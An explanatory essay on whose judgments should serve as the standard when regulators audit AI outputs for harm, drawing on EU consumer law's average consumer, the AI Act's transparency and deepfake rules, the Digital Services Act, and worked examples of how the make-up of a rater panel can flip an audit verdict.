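# Whose Judgments Should Count When Regulators Audit AI Systems for Harm

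## Why an audit of AI harm has to choose a population

An audit of an AI system for harm is a check, usually by someone other than the system's maker, on whether the system's output deceives, offends or endangers people. European Union law already requires similar checks for the largest online services, and duties for other AI systems are taking effect in stages. An auditor can check some things without asking anyone's opinion, such as whether a chatbot printed a stranger's phone number. But whether a joke is degrading or an advertisement misleading depends on how people take it, which varies from person to person. The auditor therefore has to choose a *reference population*, the group of people whose judgments the audit treats as the standard for harm, and this choice can determine whether a system passes.

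### From a pile of outputs to a verdict

Nobody can read everything a chatbot writes, so an audit begins with a sample of its outputs. *Raters* examine these outputs and record their judgments. The raters whom the auditor recruits to represent the reference population form the *panel*. An *aggregation rule*, such as a mean or a majority vote, combines their judgments into one figure or label. The auditor then compares the result with a threshold and gives a verdict.

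*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of human-like behaviour in chatbots, illustrates the first two steps. The researchers sampled 924 turns of dialogue and recruited 37 professional raters, three of whom judged each turn, answering yes or no to whether particular behaviours were present. They balanced the sample across models and deliberately oversampled the rarer behaviours. That makes sense for testing whether people can recognise a behaviour, but an auditor who wanted to know how often users meet it would first have to correct for the oversampling.

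An audit also has to choose how to combine raters' judgments. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, let each rater pick up to two harms for a short scenario and kept the harms that at least half of the raters picked. If no harm reached half, it kept the top-ranked one. Under this rule, a harm picked by four raters in ten is excluded if at least five in ten pick another harm.

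Most published AI safety tests compress the judgments further. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standardised tests for comparing systems, and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. The paper also recommends that benchmark makers state whose values inform their judgments of harm, for example those of experts or of affected communities.

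### Where the law calls for an audit

Two EU laws matter most here. The first, the Digital Services Act (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022), requires providers of very large online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services, including their algorithms, at least once a year. They must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, after OpenAI, its maker, declared at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). How much of ChatGPT the duties cover is unsettled. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the duties apply to its search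 function, whose 159.1 million EU users are only some of ChatGPT's total. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess.

The AI Act calls for two other kinds of check. A *conformity assessment* establishes whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The second check is *model evaluation*, which makers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must carry out. The chapter on such models has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026. Assessors still have few official methods to follow.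 By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out a much more developed procedure for audits under the Digital Services Act. These audits test whether a provider has met its legal duties, and people's ratings of outputs would be used as evidence. Before starting any procedures, the auditor must set the audit criteria and a *materiality threshold*, the point beyond which deviations or errors would affect the findings. The auditor must use representative samples, justify their size, and pay attention where appropriate to minors, vulnerable groups and minorities. The auditor then gives each duty a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative",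 and one negative conclusion on a legal duty makes the overall opinion on those duties negative.

The regulation's sampling rules cover data and information, but they do not settle who should judge a sampled output. Its closest provision is a requirement to examine whether, and how, the provider tested its assumptions about a risk with the groups most impacted by it. That requirement is a reason to consult those groups, but it does not make their judgment the standard.

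### Three questions to put to people

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a disability benefit. The reply gets the eligibility rules wrong and adds a joke about claimants who fake their symptoms. An auditor could ask people three different questions about the reply.

*Would this mislead a reader, or change what a reader does?* Answering this requires a prediction, which is right or wrong regardless of anyone's opinion. In principle, the auditor could test it by showing the reply to people who might claim the benefit and counting how many give up. The likely readers are therefore the people whose behaviour matters, but they may not be the best at predicting it. A welfare adviser who has watched hundreds of claims fail might predict the effect better than the claimants would, and a person whom the reply has misled will report nothing wrong with it.

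*Is this offensive or unacceptable?* This question calls for an evaluation. No experiment can show how offensive the joke is apart from some community's standards, so choosing the community means choosing the standard. The national public has a good claim to be asked what a service may say to anyone in the country, but the service's users have a better claim when the issue is whether the joke breaks that service's norms.

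Only people who have encountered an output can answer the question "Did this hurt you?", because it is about their own experience. For this joke, the most important answers come from disabled people. Most people in a nationally representative sample would have nothing to report, so the average would be low and would reflect how few people the joke was aimed at more than how badly it hurt them.

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether answers to factual questions can be used to infer judgments about whether a rule has been broken. They took 2,000 items in each of four settings (photographs of clothing, meals and dogs, and comments from online forums) and wrote a simple rule for each setting, such as a code for dogs in an apartment building. Some participants answered only factual questions about the features that the rule prohibited, such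 as whether a dog was large. Others saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Twenty people judged each item in each condition.

If people reasoned as the shortcut assumes, the two sets of answers would match, because any one of the listed features was enough to break the rule. Instead, participants were less likely to find a violation than to report the features that made one. The share of raters whose answers implied a violation differed between conditions by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments, and by about 20 for meals and dogs. Verdicts differed significantly for 37.8% of the meals. The gap remained when the researchers told the first group what setting the items were for. Reporting facts and applying a rule don't differ in quite the same way as predicting and evaluating. Still, both groups came from the same online labour market, so wording alone can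 change a verdict even when the population stays the same.

People's own experience of harm can also differ from their judgment of harm to others. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, most raters scored the harm to themselves lower than the harm to others. The gap was about a third as large among Black raters as among White raters. The researchers concluded that raters had different "others" in mind. An auditor who asks only "is this harmful?" leaves each rater to decide who might be harmed, and so averages answers to different questions.

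### Imagined people and real ones

Lawyers have long used a *constructed standard*, which is an imagined person, such as the reasonable person, whose reaction a judge or regulator infers without surveying anyone. A *measured standard* is one that an auditor finds by asking a sample of real people.

The constructed kind costs little, is fairly stable, and can express how people ought to react as well as how they do. It suits a court judging one advertisement better than an audit of several thousand outputs, because no judge will rule on each output. Raters have to apply the standard instead, and when asked what a reasonable person would think, each rater imagines a different one. The image study suggests that these imagined people will differ by group.

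The danger with a measured standard is that the panel may differ from the population it represents. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use, looked at 13 papers on language technology that included user evaluations. Three had recruited experts in the relevant field. The others either gave no details of their participants' background or relied on crowdworkers and students, who may not resemble the intended users.

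Survey weighting can partly correct for an unrepresentative panel of raters. The auditor records the characteristics of the raters that affect their answers, looks up how common those characteristics are in the population, and gives more weight to raters from underrepresented groups. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) reports that models for detecting offensive language performed worse when they learned from unrepresentative raters, and that an adjustment of this sort improved their calibration without new ratings. But someone must first decide which population the panel should resemble, such as the users of a service or the adults of a country.

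### How the mix of raters decides the verdict

A small invented example shows how much can hang on this. Raters score a system's outputs for harm from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), and the system fails if the average reaches 1.5. Raters from group A give it 0.8 on average. Raters from group B give it 2.4. If *p* is the share of the panel that comes from group A, the panel's average is

0.8*p* + 2.4(1 − *p*) = 2.4 − 1.6*p*.

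| Group A's share | Group B's share | Average score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.800 | pass |
| 80% | 20% | 1.120 | pass |
| 57% | 43% | 1.488 | pass |
| 56% | 44% | 1.504 | fail |
| 50% | 50% | 1.600 | fail |
| 0% | 100% | 2.400 | fail |

With the same system and the same individual judgments, a panel that is 80% group A passes the system with a score of 1.12, and a half-and-half panel fails it with 1.6. The result changes from pass to fail when group A's share drops below 56.25%. On a panel of 100 people with 57 from group A, replacing one typical member of A with a typical member of B would therefore turn a pass into a fail.

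Hiring more raters doesn't help. Ten thousand people split 80 to 20 would give a more precise 1.12, but that would still be the wrong figure if the reference population were half group A rather than 80%. Neither group is mistaken. If the outputs mock group B, its members may be reporting something that A has no way to feel. The averages also depend on a step from 0 to 1 being as much harm as a step from 3 to 4, an assumption that Yu and colleagues found benchmark makers seldom defend.

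The example matters because groups of raters often disagree in practice. In *PluriHarms* (2026), raters' demographic and psychological traits predicted how harmful they found the same material.

### The candidates

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several answers to the question of whose judgments should count. One is a hypothetical average person, such as EU law's *average consumer*, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Another is the service's own users, who see the output every day and can reveal harms that audits overlook, as *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes. Broadcasting regulators have long used the standards of the national public, on the view that material that reaches everyone should meet standards everyone has a say in. There is also a case for asking the people whom the output targets or exposes most. *Whose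 Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawai'i, argues along these lines that closeness to the cultural context should shape whose judgments carry weight. Trained assessors can apply a written rule consistently, and some auditors now replace them with a *model judge*, a language model that scores outputs. Finally, an auditor can preserve systematic disagreement between groups, which Yu and colleagues call "signal, not noise", by publishing a separate result for each group.

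## The case for a hypothetical average person: EU consumer law and the AI Act

EU judges have worked out the average consumer in more detail than any of the other candidates. They have used this imagined person since the 1990s to decide whether labels and advertisements mislead, and the drafters of the AI Act borrowed the figure for some of its rules.

### A box of eggs

The Court of Justice of the European Union set out the test in *Gut Springenheide* (C-210/96) in 1998. A German company sold eggs in boxes labelled "six-grain", with a slip inside praising the feed's effect on the eggs. The six cereals made up only 60% of the feed, and the German authorities thought the wording misled buyers. Germany's Federal Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether judges should find out what actual buyers expected or work from an objective idea of a buyer and, if actual expectations mattered,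 what percentage of buyers had to be wrong.

The Court answered that a judge must work from what an average consumer would presumably expect, and it described this consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Judges should generally be able to do this without help. A judge who finds it particularly difficult may order an opinion poll or an expert's report as guidance, under the conditions set by national law. National law then also determines what share of misled consumers is large enough to matter.

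A poll is therefore evidence of how the average consumer would understand a label, but it doesn't settle the question. Suppose a poll had found that 30% of shoppers took "six-grain" to mean that the hens ate nothing else. The judge would still have to decide whether a reasonably observant shopper would have made the same mistake, or whether the 30% had barely looked at the box. This matters most when only a minority of people are misled. German courts had sometimes held an advertisement misleading when it fooled only 10 to 15% of its audience, but under the average-consumer test, a label can fool that many people and remain lawful.

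The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) brought the average consumer standard from case law into legislation. Under Article 5(2), a practice is unfair if it meets two conditions. It must be contrary to professional diligence, roughly the care that customers can expect of an honest trader, and it must materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour, or be likely to. The average consumer here means the average person the practice reaches or is addressed to. If the trader directs the practice at a particular group, the standard is the average member of that group.

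Article 5(3) adds a rule for practices that are likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group whose members are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If the trader could reasonably have foreseen this effect, the test is the perspective of the average member of that group, even if the trader did not target them.

Whether a message is legal can depend on how a judge defines the group it affects. For example, a hypothetical company might sell subscriptions to a companion app whose chatbot acts as a friend and says it will be lonely when a subscriber tries to cancel. If the company markets the app to adults in general, the reference person is the average adult the message reaches, who may well not be swayed. If it markets the app to teenagers, the reference person is the average teenager. If the message would sway only subscribers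 with a cognitive disability, the company is responsible for its effect on the average member of that group, provided it could have foreseen that effect.

An authority does not need to ask how anyone would react to the practices listed in the directive's Annex I, because they are unfair in all circumstances.

The lawmakers explained their choice in recital 18, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read the directive. They wrote that it is appropriate to protect all consumers, but that applying the directive proportionately and effectively calls for a benchmark. That benchmark is the average consumer, taking into account social, cultural and linguistic factors. They added that this "is not a statistical test", and that national courts and authorities must use their own judgment to determine how the average consumer would typically react.

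The word "average" in the "average consumer" standard is a little misleading, because the standard isn't based on a statistical average. A judge could accept survey evidence that most people misread an offer and still hold that a reasonably circumspect person would have read it properly. The standard combines a prediction about what people do with a view of how much care they ought to take.

### What *Compass Banca* added

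In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), decided in November 2024, the Court considered how rational the average consumer is. Italy's competition authority had acted against a bank that offered personal loans together with insurance unrelated to the loan. The concern was that framing the two products as a package could lead customers to believe that the loan depended on the insurance. Italy's Council of State asked whether the average consumer was still the fully rational actor of economics textbooks, or someone who decides on limited information and takes mental shortcuts, as behavioural research suggests.

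The Court kept the old definition of the average consumer but held that it allows for cognitive biases, which can impair the decisions of even a reasonably well-informed and observant person. It declined to presume that biases have this effect, so offering a loan and insurance together is not automatically aggressive or unfair. An authority must show that the practice would materially distort the average consumer's behaviour in the particular circumstances.

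That makes experiments more useful. The maker of the companion app could show the lonely message to a random half of the subscribers who try to cancel, and a neutral confirmation to the other half. If 80% of the neutral group cancelled but only 60% of the other group did, the message changed what ordinary subscribers did. Before *Compass Banca*, the company could have replied that a circumspect person would not have been swayed. That reply is weaker now, though the judge still has to connect the subscribers in the experiment with the hypothetical average consumer.

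### Several reference people in one Act

The AI Act's provisions differ in whose perspective matters, and only some of them refer to the average person.

| AI Act provision | Subject | Whose perspective or characteristics count |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulation and deception | The average individual in the targeted group, or failing that specific individuals |
| Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting vulnerabilities | People vulnerable through age, disability or their social or economic situation |
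| Article 10(3) and (4) | Data for high-risk systems | The people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, in that setting |
| Article 50(1) | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | The average member of the intended and foreseeable audience, with special protection for vulnerable users |
| Article 50(3) | Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Everyone exposed |
| Article 50(4) | Labelling deepfakes | Any part of the foreseeable audience that the content may deceive |

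Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting behaviour, where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect alone is enough, somebody has to judge whether behaviour has changed and whose. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) use the average individual in the group that the system targets as the reference, with a fallback to specific individuals.

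The fallback matters more for a chatbot than for a billboard. Everyone who passes a billboard sees the same words, so it makes sense to ask how a typical passer-by would take them. But a chatbot may write a message for one person, based on what that person has told it in confidence over months, and then there is no group of recipients to average. An auditor could still imagine a typical user reading the transcript, but that would leave out the personal tailoring that made the message work.

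Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act separately covers systems that exploit people made vulnerable by their age, disability, or social or economic circumstances. Because the provision specifies whose vulnerability counts, asking whether someone without that vulnerability would have resisted would defeat its purpose.

### When is it obvious that you are talking to a machine?

Article 50(1) is the AI Act's clearest borrowing from consumer law. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. Providers are exempt if this is obvious to a person who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, taking into account the circumstances and context of use.

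The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the exemption. Their cover sheet, dated 20 July 2026 and numbered C(2026) 5054 final, refers to the approval of a draft, but the Commission has since confirmed on its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) that it adopted them. The page had no reference to the EU's Official Journal when it was last updated on 5 November. The guidelines are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

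A provider that wants the exemption must show that it applies. Paragraph 44 of the guidelines sets out two steps. The provider first identifies the audience, meaning the people it intends the system for and those the system is reasonably likely to reach. For a robot in a shopping centre, that includes passers-by, even if the provider did not intend the robot for them. The provider then considers how well informed, observant and circumspect an average member of that audience is, given the context.

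The European Commission expects less of the average member of the audience when that audience is likely to include children, elderly people or people with disabilities, and more when only professionals can use the system. The provider must also consider people's familiarity with digital technology and AI, along with social, cultural and linguistic factors. It then asks whether this average person would find it obvious that they are interacting with an AI system. The interaction counts as obvious only if "almost no doubt" remains. It isn't enough that people generally know chatbots exist, because they may still fail to recognise one.

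Up to this point vulnerable users count as part of an average, and an average can hide them. Suppose that 95 of every 100 visitors to a shop's helpdesk belong to a group in which 98% recognise the chatbot as AI. The other five belong to a group in which 60% do. Overall recognition is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%.

Including the second group lowers the overall figure by less than two percentage points, to 96%, although two in five of its members believe they are writing to a human. With a figure that high, a provider could plausibly argue that it is obvious to users that they are writing to an AI system.

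Under paragraph 45, a provider cannot rely on the exemption if the general public can use the system and that public includes vulnerable people for whom the interaction with AI is less obvious. The size of the vulnerable group makes no difference. The shop has to tell all its visitors that they are writing to an AI system, because five in a hundred may not notice.

The Commission's examples fit this reading. Coding assistants available only to professional developers are exempt, as are diagnostic tools for trained health professionals. A realistic robotic pet is not exempt, nor is a helpdesk chatbot whose replies people may mistake for a human's. Computer-controlled characters in a single-player game are exempt only if their nature is obvious to all users, including vulnerable ones. For a product open to the public, the average-person standard matters little, because the provider has to identify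 the foreseeable users most likely to be mistaken.

This differs greatly from the directive, under which a trader may legally mislead some inattentive customers. The burden on businesses probably explains much of the difference. Losing the exemption usually means displaying a notice, and the European Commission considers a single prominent one before the first interaction sufficient in most instances. Riskier settings, such as AI companions, are likely to need periodic reminders as well. But a trader must stop a commercial practice held to be unfair, and a prohibition under Article 5 takes a system off the market. Allowing the effect on any susceptible minority to decide those cases would therefore be far more burdensome.

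### Deepfakes without an average viewer

For deepfakes, the Commission drops the average-person standard. Article 50(4) requires organisations and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as an image, sound recording or video made or altered by AI that resembles existing people, things, places or events and that "a person" would wrongly take to be genuine or true. The definition does not specify which person.

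Paragraph 115 of the guidelines rules out using a hypothetical average person to decide whether content is a deepfake. The organisation has to consider the diverse people who may foreseeably see the content, especially children, the elderly and others with less digital or general knowledge, because they are easier to deceive. If the content would look authentic to that part of the audience, that may be enough to make it a deepfake. The wording of the Act supports this, because its definition of a deepfake refers only to "a person", with no minimum of care or knowledge, whereas Article 50(1) refers to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person.

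Suppose a charity posts an AI-generated video of a flooded town on its public social media page. Most adults notice the smeared street signs and realise AI made the video, but some older viewers believe the town has flooded. The charity might not have to label the video under an average-viewer test, but it probably does under paragraph 115.

The European Commission sets limits on this. An organisation has to consider only the audience it can reasonably foresee from how it distributes the content, and need not assume that a video in a staff newsletter will reach the whole country. The audience's expectations also matter. Cinema audiences, for example, do not take special effects for records of real events. The content must also resemble something that exists or plausibly could. The Commission's examples of content outside the definition include an advertisement in which mice argue about cheese,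 which would not be a deepfake even if a four-year-old believed the mice were real. Judging what could plausibly exist therefore still requires a constructed baseline.

One advertisement can be subject to both standards. The Commission counts an AI-generated picture of a product as a deepfake if it can mislead the audience about how the product really looks. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a judge would ask whether that picture distorts the average consumer's decisions. The Commission treats the two kinds of deception as distinct, so the advertiser might satisfy consumer law and still have to label the picture. An auditor who reported one "deception rate" for the picture would leave out which test the rate was based on.

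Article 50(3) of the AI Act requires organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation to inform everyone exposed to it, including children, so no one has to estimate what an average person would notice.

### Data that fit the people

Article 10 of the AI Act sets statistical requirements for the data used to develop high-risk systems, whereas recital 18 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive says that the average consumer test is not a statistical one. Under Article 10(3), training, validation and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Under Article 10(4), the data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system is meant to be used,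 to the extent that its purpose requires.

A provider testing a recruitment system for Portuguese warehouses could therefore not rely on data about American office workers. It is less clear whether the same reasoning covers raters. Article 10(3) naturally reads as a rule about the people whom the data describe. But if a test set consists of outputs with human harm ratings attached, the ratings are data too, and a set whose ratings all come from one country may not suit a system used in another. This argument relies on the Article's wording, and no such duty has been established. The duty would apply only to high-risk systems, and only once the postponed requirements begin to apply, so it would not cover most ordinary conversations with a general-purpose chatbot.

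### Why an imagined person appeals to lawmakers

The best argument for using a hypothetical average person is that a company has to know the rule before it acts. A firm about to release a chatbot can get legal advice on what a reasonably careful user would understand. If legality depended on a survey, the firm would either learn the result after the release or commission its own survey and then argue with the regulator about the wording. The wording would be worth disputing, because the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues showed that wording alone can change a verdict.

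Proportionality, which the lawmakers invoked in recital 18, is also a serious reason to use the average person as the standard. Almost any statement misleads someone, so a rule that protected the least attentive reader of every sentence would forbid much harmless speech. The directive expressly allows advertising claims that are exaggerated or not meant to be taken literally. The European Commission also cautions that warnings can cause "banner blindness", in which people see so many notices that they stop reading them.

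A hypothetical average consumer also suits the single market, because a company that sells in 27 countries would rather follow one standard than the results of 27 national polls. The record is mixed. In the explanatory memorandum to the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, the European Commission recalls that its review of consumer law found divergent national interpretations, which contributed to fragmentation and legal uncertainty. National laws implementing the directive also differ, so the average-consumer standard is not the only cause. Still, a shared description of the average consumer has not been enough to make judges in different countries imagine the same person.

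Using a hypothetical average person spares small firms and busy consumer authorities the cost of a poll. It can also keep a standard in place when public attitudes shift. If every app used fake countdown timers, people might come to regard them as normal and say in a survey that they find them acceptable, but a judge could still hold that the timers deceive.

However, all of these arguments concern deception. Being informed, observant and circumspect helps the average consumer avoid being misled. These qualities have no bearing on whether a joke about disabled claimants is offensive, and being more circumspect would not make a disabled reader less hurt by it. To use the average consumer to judge offensiveness, an auditor would have to give that person moral views and a social position, which neither the directive nor the case law supplies.

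### Whether anyone resembles the average consumer

The oldest complaint about the law's "average consumer" is that real people don't behave like one. They skim, click the large button and give up on cancelling when it takes six screens. In *Compass Banca*, the Court of Justice accepted part of this complaint, but left authorities to prove the bias in each case.

BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist by the federation of European consumer organisations, puts the financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion or more a year. BEUC wants lawmakers to change the definition of the average consumer so that it reflects "all consumers' potential vulnerability online". The harm figure supports taking some action, but it is weaker evidence for changing the definition. Much of the harm could come from practices that are already illegal and that nobody has stopped,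 and a new definition would not help with those.

A better argument starts from how digital services work. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, trace manipulative and addictive design to business models that depend on engagement, and to "structural asymmetries of power and information" between companies and their customers. On this view, nearly anyone can be vulnerable, because a company that can test thousands of versions of a screen, and knows when each user is tired or short of money, can find a weak moment to exploit. BEUC's examples of labels in commercial consumer profiles include "eating disorder" and "fragile senior".

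Personalisation also makes the directive harder to apply. Article 5(2) refers to the average consumer whom a practice reaches, and Article 5(3) to a clearly identifiable group. When software picks a different approach for each person, each practice may reach only one person. An auditor could instead treat the software's method of choosing as the practice and examine its effect across all users. That seems more promising, but it requires measuring the effect through an experiment and with data from the company.

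A poll would not necessarily do better, because the companion app's subscribers might wrongly tell an interviewer that the lonely message had no effect on them. The objection applies to judges who guess at behaviour that someone could observe, but much less to using an imagined person to decide how much care consumers may legally be expected to take.

### The dispute over the Digital Fairness Act

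The argument became legislative while the Commission was preparing its reform. BEUC wanted a new definition. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, told the Commission in response to its call for evidence that such ideas would lead to "vague standards that upend settled principles of EU law". CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a report from a Brussels research centre that lists Apple, Temu and TikTok among the members associated with the project, saw no need for a fundamental revision.

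Both standards are vague. Everyone is potentially vulnerable, so a judge who took "potential vulnerability" literally could not tell a persuasive advertisement from an unlawful one. "Reasonably circumspect" is also imprecise, and it seems settled mainly because judges have had more than twenty-five years to get used to it.

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed repealing the directive and moving its contents into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state without national legislation. The Commission says the proposal keeps the general clause on unfair practices and maintains the level of consumer protection. The proposal is closer to what DIGITALEUROPE asked for than to a new definition of the average consumer.

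The larger change is to the rule on vulnerable groups. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new Article 5(3) would replace "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity" with disability, age, credulity, or any specific misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this as recognising that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, not only membership of a category. They also note a clarification that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice the rules protect.

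Both changes would matter to the companion app. A man of forty who subscribed the week after his wife died is neither young nor disabled, so under the present directive his lawyer would have to argue that grief made him credulous. The proposed wording covers bereavement more naturally, and his choice to stay subscribed would clearly count as a decision the law protects. The new wording would also make an auditor's work harder. Recruiters can screen panel members for age and disability, but recent misfortune is temporary and private, and people going through it are poor candidates for a rating task.

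Other parts of the proposal would reduce how often anyone needs to imagine a consumer. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes nearly twenty new obligations on digital fairness, and a breach of any of them would be unfair in itself. One is a ban on interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act already applies this rule to online platforms, and the proposal would extend it to all traders. Designs on a new blacklist of deceptive practices would be unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to the list without a full legislative procedure. If the list included fake countdown timers, an auditor would only need to show that a timer was fake.

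Protection against personalised exploitation is weaker. The proposed ban on harmful personalised pricing would apply only if the trader is reasonably sure that the customer is a minor or a vulnerable person, and traders would not have to collect more data to find out. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog also notes that the option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but that the proposal's article on advertising omits this ban.

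BEUC supported the proposal in a press release the day before publication, *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, though it had asked for more. Peters (2026), writing for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, objected in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* that the proposal duplicates existing law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had yet to take positions when the proposal came out, and either could still seek to change the definition. The regulation would apply 12 months after it enters into force, and the 2005 directive, with its average consumer standard, remains the law until then.

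## The case for the service's own users: the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act usually refers to "recipients of the service", the people and organisations that use an online service, rather than to the average consumer. Unlike the average consumer, these recipients are real, so a company can count them and an auditor can ask them questions.

### Who counts as a recipient

Article 3 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) defines a recipient as any natural or legal person who uses an intermediary service, in particular to seek information or make it accessible. Recital 2 adds that business users, consumers and other users all count. The definition doesn't require recipients to be careful, well informed or even honest. On a social network, recipients include a pensioner reading the news, the newspaper that posted it and a fraudster impersonating the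 newspaper.

The average consumer does appear in Article 6(3), which concerns online marketplaces. A company that stores other people's material is normally not liable for illegal items it doesn't know about. A marketplace loses this protection from liability under consumer law if it presents a product in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the marketplace, or a seller it controls, is supplying it. Since the liability comes from consumer law, it makes sense that the reference person does too.

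Article 25(1) of the Digital Services Act prohibits providers of online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates the recipients of their service, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It does not refer to an average person or require that a minimum share of recipients be deceived. Article 25(2) excludes practices already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law. The directive's average-consumer standard therefore applies to a button that tricks people into buying something, but Article 25 protects recipients from a label that misleads them about who wrote a post.

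Article 28 requires platforms accessible to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for those minors, so evidence that the typical user is safe would not be enough.

The systemic risk duties in Articles 34 and 35 extend well beyond a service's users, because they include risks to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and people's physical and mental well-being. Harm to an election, for example, also affects voters who have never used the service. Recital 90 therefore calls on companies to test their assumptions with the groups most affected and, where appropriate, to involve representatives of users and other groups the service may affect, as well as independent experts and civil society organisations. It suggests surveys, focus groups and round tables, but gives no rule for what to do when the people consulted disagree.

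### What auditors have to go on

Article 37 requires auditors to be independent of the company and to have proven expertise in risk management. Their report must describe their methods and list any third parties they consulted. If their opinion isn't positive, they must recommend fixes, and the company has a month to respond. But neither Article 37 nor Delegated Regulation 2024/436 specifies whose judgment of harm the auditors should use.

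Under the European Commission's delegated regulation, the company must give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and those benchmarks could fill this gap by default. If a company has measured confusion only among adults who log in every day, an auditor who adopts its benchmark also adopts that population.

There may often be no measurement to adopt. X's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024), an audit of the social network formerly called Twitter, left out any obligation for which there was too little evidence to support any level of assurance.

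### The blue checkmark

In decision C(2025) 8630 of 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three infringements. Two concerned X's archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. The third was a breach of Article 25(1), and that finding depended on what users thought X's blue badge meant.

From 2009, Twitter gave the badge to well-known people and organisations after confirming their identity. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, it began selling the badge to anyone for about $8 a month. Impersonators bought it at once, and the company paused sales after two days. When it resumed them in December, buyers needed an account at least 90 days old and a confirmed phone number, but they still didn't have to prove their identity. The badge looked almost the same as before, and anyone who clicked on it read "This account is verified".

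The Commission based most of its case on the design. For 13 years, the badge had meant that Twitter had checked who was behind an account, and similar badges on other networks still implied such a check. X's explanation of the new meaning was three clicks away from the timeline. The Commission estimated from X's staffing figures that reviewers spent at most 53 to 79 seconds on each application. X had also acknowledged in a risk assessment that some users might mistakenly think it had verified subscribers' identities. When asked for its research on how users understood the badge, X replied that it had done none.

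### One survey, and no Europeans in it

The only measurement of what people believed came from a survey by Xiao, Wang and colleagues at Princeton University, reported in *Account Verification on Social Media* (2023). They recruited American adults in January 2023 through Prolific, an online recruitment service. The sample matched the US population by age, gender and race. They kept 299 responses after discarding one. Respondents chose from a list the requirements they thought an account had to meet to get a verification badge.

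| Badge | Thought it required proof of identity | Thought it required payment |
|---|---|---|
| Social media in general | 87% | 8% |
| Facebook | 75% | 9% |
| TikTok | 65% | 11% |
| Twitter (blue) | 52% | 57% |

Of the 299 respondents, 154 were wrong about Twitter's blue badge. Most respondents knew that it was for sale, but at least 25 of them must also have thought that buyers had to prove who they were, since the two groups add up to more than 299.

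The Commission quoted the researchers' summary that "more than half" had misunderstood the label. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the true figure could be as low as 46%. A label that misleads 46% of its readers is still very misleading, so the margin of error hardly helps X.

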